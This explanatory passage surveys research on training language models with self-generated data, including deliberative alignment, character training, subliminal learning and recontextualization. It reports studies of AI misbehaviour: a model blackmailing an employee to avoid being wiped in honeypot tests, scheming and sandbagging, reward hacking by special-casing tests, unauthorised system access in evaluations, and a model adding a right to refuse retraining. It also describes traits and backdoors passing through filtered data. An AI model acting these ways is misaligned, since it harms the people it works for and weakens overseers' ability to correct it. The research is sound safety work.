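OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives prompts sorted by safety category, together with the part of the specification that covers each category. It writes a chain of thought and an answer.
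3. A reward model with access to the specification scores the results, and a filter discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining outputs, including the chains of thought.
5. The model goes through RL, with the same reward model scoring its outputs.

The fourth step differs from Constitutional AI, which left the critiques out of the training data and kept only the revised answers. OpenAI argues that a model trained that way never learns the rules directly and has to infer them from examples. In the fourth step, the chains of thought quote and apply the rules, so the model learns to recall them without seeing them in the prompt.

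In one example, a user asks o1 how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. The request is in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter by 13 places, and the user tells o1 not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to get around its rules, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and concludes that it should refuse.

OpenAI found that o1 struck a better balance than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between refusing harmful requests disguised to get past safety training and answering harmless ones. But OpenAI tested the finished model, after RL, and GPT-4o had no comparable reasoning stage, so these results are weak evidence of how much the supervised stage achieves by itself.

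*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* later applied the procedure to scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them. The researchers wrote a specification against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work and deliberately underperforming. They trained o3 and o4-mini with SFT and RL on synthetic tasks in which rules conflicted, then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert behaviour fell a lot but did not disappear, and part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested. Hidden goals could survive the training, and later training for capabilities removed some of the benefit.

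*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models.

### Measuring misaligned actions

The most informative experiments on self-written safety data are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They used *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something harmful. In one, the model is an agent that handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that the company has decided to wipe it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. It can blackmail Kyle or accept being wiped. One of the other two honeypots gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and the other gives it a chance to frame someone for a crime.

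The main measure is the share of harmful responses, averaged over the three scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in most of these experiments, started at 22%. Anthropic finished pretraining the model before publishing the scenarios, so it could not have learned about them from pretraining.

The researchers also ran an automated audit covering a much wider range of misbehaviour, to check whether training had changed the model's behaviour in general or only its response to the honeypots.

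They think the harmful behaviour came mostly from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the alignment data for Claude 4 was ordinary chats without tools. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of whom behave badly in fiction. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

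### Filtering good behaviour

The researchers first tried training on scenarios that resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A judge model kept only transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, leaving about 10,000. Training on these reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for RL worked even less well, probably because that model was bad at judging behaviour in such situations.

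The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt when sampling the transcripts and removed them before training. The most effective instructions told the model to admit uncertainty about the right course of action, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving final decisions to humans. The same kind of judge filtered the transcripts, and this time training lowered the rate to about 3%.

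| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filter only | 30M | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, added instructions and filter | 29M | About 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | 85M | About 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3M | About 1% |
| Advice, without revising the prompts | – | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | – | 19% |

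Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so differences in the number of transcripts do not explain the gap between filtering alone and filtering with added instructions.

The training may have achieved so little because filtering barely changed the target distribution. Suppose Sonnet 4 resisted the bait in 78% of the training scenarios, the same rate as in the tests. The filter then moves the target distribution by only $-\log 0.78$, or 0.25 nats, less than a third of the first-round shift in the earlier example with three styles of mathematics answer. Most of the accepted transcripts are what the model would have written anyway, and few transcripts pass the filter in scenarios where the model almost always misbehaves.

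The judge also checked only what the assistant did, so an assistant that ignored the chance to do harm passed as easily as one that considered it and explained why it was wrong. STaR has a similar problem, because it can keep right answers reached through poor reasoning. The added instructions changed nearly every transcript, including those that would have passed without them. In one sample written without the instructions, an assistant that inspects damaged ships spends most of its analysis on its goals and its rival's failings, then rejects sabotage in a sentence. When an assistant in a sample written with the instructions is asked to improve its chances by altering performance records, it explains that this would be falsification, says that the comparison is unfair, and plans to raise the matter through proper channels.

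The experiment leaves open whether a better filter would have helped. A judge that also scored the quality of the reasoning might have found more useful transcripts among the original samples, if the model had written any.

Changing the prompt during training can also help. The researchers added a system prompt before highly aligned responses, telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Such a prompt normally makes misbehaviour more likely. Training on the responses with this prompt lowered the rate of harmful actions more than training on them without it.

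### Advice and the final rewrite

The best dataset, which the researchers call "difficult advice", is quite different from the test. In it, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. The assistant uses no tools, and its own survival is not at stake.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Attacks now move faster than analysts can respond, but an automated defence once accidentally cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold because it does not know the grid well enough. It suggests automating reversible, low-impact measures and keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

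To write these conversations, Claude derives scenarios from sections of the constitution, drafts the prompts, and revises them to sound more like real users. It then answers with added instructions in the system prompt, as in the test-like set. Finally, a new instance of Claude reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to follow that section more closely.

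Training on only 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result of the 85-million-token set. Without the final rewrite, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely better than before training. Leaving out the revision of the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

Rewriting an answer, as in Constitutional AI, can produce one that none of the model's samples contained. The improvement still draws on outside information, because people wrote the constitution that guides the rewriting. The model applies the constitution to thousands of specific cases.

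However, these results do not show that rewriting always beats adding instructions. The advice answers without the final rewrite also came from a prompt with added instructions, and they barely helped. But in the test-like set, added instructions without rewriting brought the rate down to 3%. The two datasets differed in subject, size and exact instructions, any of which could explain why added instructions helped much more in one than in the other. Kutasov and colleagues also expect newer models to need fewer stages, since a stronger model may write a good answer on the first attempt.

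Training on the advice changed how the model reasoned in the honeypots. A model that blackmails Kyle typically calls the situation "an ethical gray area" and then puts its goal first. After training, the model listed five options, including blackmail, reporting the affair and trying to preserve itself. It rejected those three and accepted the wipe as a legitimate company decision. The training data contained only reasons given to users, with no hidden chain of thought, yet the change carried over to the model's own decisions.

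### Why training close to the test failed the audit

Training on test-like scenarios greatly improved the honeypot scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the broader audit. The small advice set produced the best overall audit result. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on synthetic honeypots. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on synthetic honeypots.

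A set of similar examples can be consistent with several lessons. An assistant that refuses to sabotage a rival in thousands of scenarios may have learned not to harm others for the sake of its goals, or to refuse whenever a story presents an obvious temptation. Either lesson produces a perfect score on the honeypots, but only the first helps in other situations. The advice set makes the narrow lesson less likely, because the assistant never faces the temptation itself and has to explain its recommendation.

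Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use a deliberately trivial example to show that the same fine-tuning data can teach different values, depending on the explanation a model has read beforehand. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about a model's values. One copy read that the model preferred certain cheeses because they were affordable, and the other read that it preferred them because of their connection with American culture. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same data, which contained only the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

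The researchers then used this method, which adds a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, to reduce harmful actions. In their test, an email agent again discovered that it might be replaced, but the fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations. They compared the method with a baseline modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, which trains a model on answers and chains of thought that follow the specification. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

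| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Baseline modelled on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

This is the clearest evidence here about what the supervised stage achieves without RL. The supervised stage alone worked well on one model and modestly on the other, and it improved further with much more data. The researchers varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. On Qwen3-32B, the baseline eventually matched the new method, but by then both scored close to zero and the test was too easy to distinguish them.

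Li and colleagues also compared specifications with the same five rules. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B misused its safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

Kutasov and colleagues obtained similar benefits from model-written documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of these before fine-tuning cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted the test. The documents taught facts about the constitution better than chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that models already learn facts from documents, while chats in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach them to make things up.

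The improvement also lasted through further training. The researchers ran RL on several versions of a smaller model, and those trained on the documents continued to do better than the one that was not. In the anti-scheming experiments, by contrast, later training eroded the gains. But the RL tasks here targeted harmlessness, so training for unrelated capabilities would be a harder test.

### Training a character

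Developers also use self-written text to shape a model's general manner and values, a process called *character training*. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published full details of their methods. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version that was used to give three small models eleven characters, including loving, sarcastic and deliberately malicious ones.

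For each character, the researchers write about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The first stage of training distills a larger, stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, into a small one. GLM 4.5 Air answers prompts while playing the character, and the small model answers the same prompts normally. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.

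The second stage is self-training. The small model responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts that ask it to reflect on itself, for instance by writing a biography that describes its character and beliefs. It also holds 2,000 conversations with itself, each ten turns long, in which both speakers have the same character. The model then trains on all 12,000 transcripts with SFT.

The researchers tested whether the characters were more than a surface habit by starting conversations with a neutral answer from the original model and asking the trained model to continue. A classifier then tried to identify the character. Its F1 score accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications and has a maximum of 1. The last column is from a separate test and shows how often a judge found the fully trained model's responses more coherent than those of the model after DPO alone.

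| Model | F1 after DPO | F1 after both stages | Judged more coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 88% |

Training also changed which traits the models chose. The researchers told each model to adopt one of two random traits without saying which, and a judge inferred the choice from the response. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving character. The models also chose traits opposed to the character less often, even though the written statements described only desired behaviour.

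It is unclear why the second stage helps, since no filter selects the transcripts. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the transcripts add details about the character that are not in the original statements. They did not vary the amount or source of the text, so they cannot rule out other explanations, such as the extra training. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the judge, which may have favoured the trained models.

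A model that answers the same ten questions thousands of times risks repeating itself. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections, and including them reduced the loss of diversity after training.

The researchers report no loss of general ability except in the malicious character, whose instructions encouraged misleading answers, but their scores show some smaller losses with other characters. Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. However, its score on a test of commonsense reasoning rose by more than 10 points.

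### Consistency with the model's own clean answers

Sometimes a model behaves well on a plain prompt but changes its answer when the prompt includes something irrelevant. It may agree with a user's mistaken opinion, which researchers call *sycophancy*, or comply with a harmful request inside a role-play. *Consistency training* fine-tunes the model on the altered prompts, using its own responses to the plain prompts as targets.

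Chua and colleagues introduced the main version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in 2024. The model first answers a clean prompt $x_0$, giving a response $y$. It then trains to give the same response to altered versions of that prompt, $x_1, \dots, x_m$. As *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_m)\big]$$

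Deliberative alignment and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) both use supervised fine-tuning on answers the model wrote itself, but they change the prompt between sampling and training. Deliberative alignment removes helpful text from the prompt, while BCT adds misleading text to it. The data are off-policy from the start because the model wrote the answers under a different prompt from the one used in training.

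The quality of the clean answers limits what the model can learn. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, but only 50% of the time when the user first suggests a wrong answer. Training it to match its unfiltered clean responses perfectly would raise the second figure to 80%, but the model would also copy the mistakes in the other 20%. For the same reason, BCT cannot teach a model to refuse a harmful request that it already grants when asked plainly. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

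*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares BCT with a version that trains the model's internal activations on an altered prompt to match those on the clean prompt, instead of training on the written answer. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. BCT protected better against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, while the activation method had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers had expected the activation method to do better overall.

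They also point out that a fixed set of approved responses becomes outdated as models change, and that training on it may teach a newer model an older one's habits. With consistency training, developers generate new targets from the model they are about to train, so nobody has to write approved responses separately.

### Results in newer models

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team gave this as one reason for studying generalization more closely.

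This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious form of training generalized badly and got better results only after trying many datasets. They report the methods that worked best, while Lindsey describes what often happens. They also experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and say they have no systematic evidence about larger or more capable models.

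Recent incidents support the more cautious view. Claude Opus 4.5 took no harmful actions in the honeypot tests, and Anthropic has since applied the same training methods to its production models. But in summer 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames failures of operational security. It also identifies two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The honeypots measure something very similar to the second problem, so a score of zero on them evidently did not establish that the training had fixed it.

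Another difficulty is that much of this training relies on written reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with this ability could learn to give excellent ethical explanations while making its decisions in some other way, and the mismatch would be harder to detect from its text.

Researchers are also using models to design the training. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to correct ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It improved the target benchmarks for all ten without reducing capabilities. But in the honeypot experiments, the test-like data also appeared to succeed until the audit, so improvement on a target benchmark needs a separate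 check.

A model that writes training data can also change what a model learns from it. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to accept correction and retraining even in extreme cases. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the prompts for generating the training documents and added an exception Lundqvist had not requested, allowing a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. After training, the model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it had seen, although the same technique had taught it other unusual beliefs. Lundqvist calls the evidence "highly anecdotal", and Claude may have copied a common phrase rather than added the exception deliberately.

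## Unwanted traits that pass through the filter

The exception that Claude Opus 5.5 added to Lundqvist's prompts was in plain English, so a careful reader could have caught it. In other experiments, models have picked up unwanted traits from training data in which a reader would find little or nothing wrong. The data were lists of numbers in one experiment, correct programs in another, and refusals of harmful requests in a third. Researchers strictly filtered the numbers and the programs, but not the refusals or the answers that later replaced them.

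### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a trait and tested whether it could pass the trait on through unrelated data. The experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells a model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher receives short lists of numbers and continues them.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
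4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The result is the student.

The student then names owls as its favourite animal much more often. According to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release about the version published in *Nature*, GPT-4.1 students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, while students of a teacher with no favourite named those choices 12% of the time.

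Harmful traits passed through the filter in the same way. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's number sequences became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. So did students trained on the teacher's chains of thought for mathematics problems. For that dataset, the researchers kept only chains of thought that looked aligned and led to correct answers, a stricter filter than STaR's, which checks only the answer.

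Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed something by having language models search the data for signs of the traits and by reading many examples themselves. Neither method reliably found any. The signal usually doesn't affect different models, which is the strongest evidence that it has no ordinary meaning. Training on numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, however, passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

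### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the role of the shared starting point. In outline, suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights and that the teacher's have since changed by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On an input $x$, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J(x)$ gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error and learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

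$$\Delta_S = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\, \Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J(x)\Delta_T \rVert^2\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher, and it points at least partly towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the student started from different weights, the two $J$ matrices would differ and the overlap could be negative.

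The theorem covers only one small step and does not predict which traits will appear in the student's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that classify handwritten digits. A student learned to recognise digits even though its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the ten digit classes.

Self-training meets the theorem's condition almost by definition, because the generator and the student are versions of one model. The risk of transmitting an unwanted trait arises when the generator has one that the student lacks, either because it was given extra context or because it has had more training. If the generator is the student itself under the same prompt, $\Delta_T$ is zero and this risk does not arise.

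This weakens the protection that STaR and ReST-EM get from restarting at the pretrained model each round. An unwanted trait may survive in the previous model's text even if the text shows no sign of it. The same applies when developers train a fresh copy of a model on the filtered outputs of an RL-trained version. If that version learned to exploit its reward during RL, the fresh copy might learn to do the same, even from correct, innocent-looking solutions. Cloud and colleagues warn of a similar risk with reasoning written by reward-hacking models.

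### A direction in the student's activations

The theorem concerns a teacher with altered weights, but in the owl experiment the teacher had the same weights as the student and a different prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, help to connect the two cases. They propose that the prompt acts mostly by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, which is much like a small change to its weights. With $h$ for the activations and $s$ for the system prompt, they estimate this vector as

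$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's trait vector. Cancelling that shift in the student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

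The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues added the vectors for 16 animals to an untrained Qwen model and measured how often it named each animal. These rates correlated with the preferences of students trained on numbers ($\rho = 0.75$). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and none of those preferences transferred.

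Different models represent the same trait with different vectors, which would explain why traits usually fail to transfer between them. Adding a model's own trait vector generally made its biased numbers easier to predict, but adding OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

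$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 8 means learning about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Experiments on open models had mostly used LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody could tell whether the GPT results depended on LoRA.

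Nief and colleagues varied the rank for Qwen2.5-7B and found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls, eagles and wolves. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the inverted U to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one when $\alpha$ equals $r$. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, trait transfer weakened steadily from rank 1 to rank 256.

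The effect was missing under full fine-tuning because there was too little training data. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. An earlier post by the same group, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports the same pattern for owls and dogs with up to a million sequences. The sequences had to be distinct. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

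Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting how a model can fit its data favours simple solutions, and that learning to like cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of number lists. They tested this with penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values. At rank 256, the penalties raised transfer to about the level of an unpenalised rank-8 student, or higher, although developers might have expected them to protect a model from unwanted changes.

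Subliminal learning therefore doesn't need LoRA, although LoRA makes it possible with much less data. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherently, so their figures show how strong the effect can get, not its strength in a typical training run. The amounts of data are realistic, however, since some recipes collect around 800,000 filtered examples.

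Nief and colleagues also found, and this finding still holds, that the trait appears mainly when the student is tested under the system prompt it had during fine-tuning. In one case, a student fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers under Qwen's default prompt but 13% with an empty prompt, compared with 9% before training. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the training data could miss a trait acquired this way.

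### Which traits transfer

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and tried other preferences. Politicians transferred more strongly than animals. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. Sequences of chess moves also carried preferences, though less strongly than numbers did. Some results went the other way, and students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

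The researchers also tested a third model, Ministral 8B, which showed almost no effect. They take this as a sign that the vulnerability may be avoidable. But they used only one LoRA rank and 10,000 examples per student, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that different settings could change the outcome.

Students may also acquire a trait close to the teacher's rather than the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 cases a related answer did. For example, training on data from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Testing only for the original trait would understate such a change.

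Sometimes a student picks up the topic of its teacher's trait but not the teacher's attitude towards it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-haters 39%, against 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time after learning from a teacher that loved it and 3% of the time after learning from one that hated it.

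Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals are simple, harmless traits, which limits their findings. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the list to better letter counting, a hidden backdoor and a tendency to hack in a task where the model acts as an agent. The researchers call this an existence proof and say the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

The rule about shared base models also has exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how normal-looking text transferred a liking for Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin between model families. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work on such data found subtle traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often identify. A better filter might therefore stop this kind of transfer, but it would do little about signals that only the same model can pick up.

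*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing the training data failed to stop trait transfer in many configurations. Freezing some of the model's layers helped only partly and interfered with learning the intended task. The paper's own modified fine-tuning method, liminal training, reduced the transfer while preserving much of what the student was supposed to learn.

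### Honest programs that taught hacking

A favourite animal is unrelated to numbers, so a filter for numbers is unlikely to catch it. In August 2025, researchers tested a more direct case, where the filter screened for the behaviour they wanted to avoid. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on small programming problems. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

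The researchers first sampled answers under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution". The model hacked the tests 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected ones that were not hacks, and used a judge model to remove any hacks that remained. They then searched the data by hand and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples, all of them programs without hacks, along with the reasoning that led to them.

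The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these examples with the system prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before training. When they left the system prompt in place during training, the same examples made it hack less.

This is context distillation with a harmful context. As in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the added instructions can influence every answer, but the filter removes only some answers. Their instructions were ethical and reinforced the filter, while the system prompt here worked against it.

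The researchers also report that training on honest examples without the system prompt led to nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt left in. One commenter objected that this comparison is misleading because a model trained on hacks under an instruction to hack may learn mainly to follow the instruction, so the second figure is easy to match. Training on hacks with the prompt removed led to the most hacking.

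### How honest were the kept examples?

The main dispute is about the reasoning that came before the honest programs. The filter checked only the final program. In the kept examples, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. One task was to find the smallest of three integers. The model considered adding "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", but then wrote an ordinary, correct function.

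One reader asked for a random sample of the traces, since the result would be unsurprising if they all looked like this. The researchers drew ten and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They accept that the reasoning matters. They think training on traces that focus on the tests makes the model reason about hacking more, and so hack more.

The researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples to see how much of the effect was subliminal. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. Every model still hacked more than it did after training with the system prompt left in. The researchers conclude that the effect is at least partly due to the meaning of the traces, since a purely subliminal signal should not transfer to other models. That inference would be weaker if GPT-4o-mini shared a checkpoint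 with any of the other models.

Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would help distinguish between the two explanations. Several commenters proposed this test, and most expected the extra hacking to disappear. The researchers agreed that the test would be valuable but did not include it in their report. They also tested only one kind of task, and they do not think this mechanism explains why current frontier models hack.

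The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that training on the honest programs teaches a model not to hack, while training on the reasoning teaches it to consider hacking. A model that already considers hacking most of the time has little to learn from the reasoning, so the honest programs influence it more.

### Recontextualization

If removing a bad prompt before training spreads bad behaviour, adding one might prevent it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, develops this idea. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, then trains on those answers paired with a prompt that permits or even requests that misbehaviour. For example, an honest answer might appear in training after the instruction "lie to the user".

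The method is meant for cases where the filter or reward favours something undesirable. If a good answer scores well, the model learns to behave well even when the prompt calls for bad behaviour. If a bad answer scores well, the model learns to associate such answers with prompts that request them. In both cases, training does less to encourage misbehaviour under an ordinary prompt. Kutasov and colleagues similarly put a system prompt about stopping at nothing before well-behaved answers.

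The paper reports that recontextualization prevented four kinds of misbehaviour: writing chat answers to satisfy a scoring rule at the expense of quality, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that scores the code, and sycophancy.

One experiment used best-of-50 sampling and SFT on GPT-4.1-mini, with a judge that scored answers by a crude measure such as the presence of certain keywords. Ordinary training taught the model to exploit the measure, while recontextualization left it exploiting the measure less than it had before training. Exploitation increased when the researchers used the same prompt for sampling and training, whether that prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or did not mention it. Using training prompts about irrelevant subjects did not help either. Prompts that invited overfitting in general worked better than prompts that described the specific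 trick, so developers may not need to predict exactly what the model will exploit.

The sycophancy experiment is closest to the methods in the earlier sections. Qwen3-8B-Base went through three rounds of sampling, selection and fine-tuning, with a score that rewarded both quality and flattery. The recontextualized model was less sycophantic than the ordinarily trained one, and its answers were of about the same quality.

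An RL experiment on deception is less convincing. The researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B with a reward model that favoured lies a weak detector had missed, and recontextualization reduced lying. They later found that changing the prompts had pushed many answers outside the range in which GRPO updates the model. Prompts chosen at random gave comparable results, so the smaller updates could account for the benefit. The researchers have since changed how they calculate the update.

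Recontextualization slightly reduced how well models followed instructions in some experiments, which is unsurprising, since many training examples show the model disregarding the prompt's instructions. It may also become less effective over long training runs, and it has little benefit when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%.

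### Misalignment that builds up over rounds

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with a safe model, safe answers and a harmless prompt. After repeated self-distillation, the model complied with most harmful requests. In contrast, the hacking experiment used a plainly harmful prompt, and the owl-loving teacher had its trait from the start.

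They used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. The model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a short extra text $f$, such as the single word "Excellent", and the student does not. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer $y$ and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token:

$$L_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})] \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

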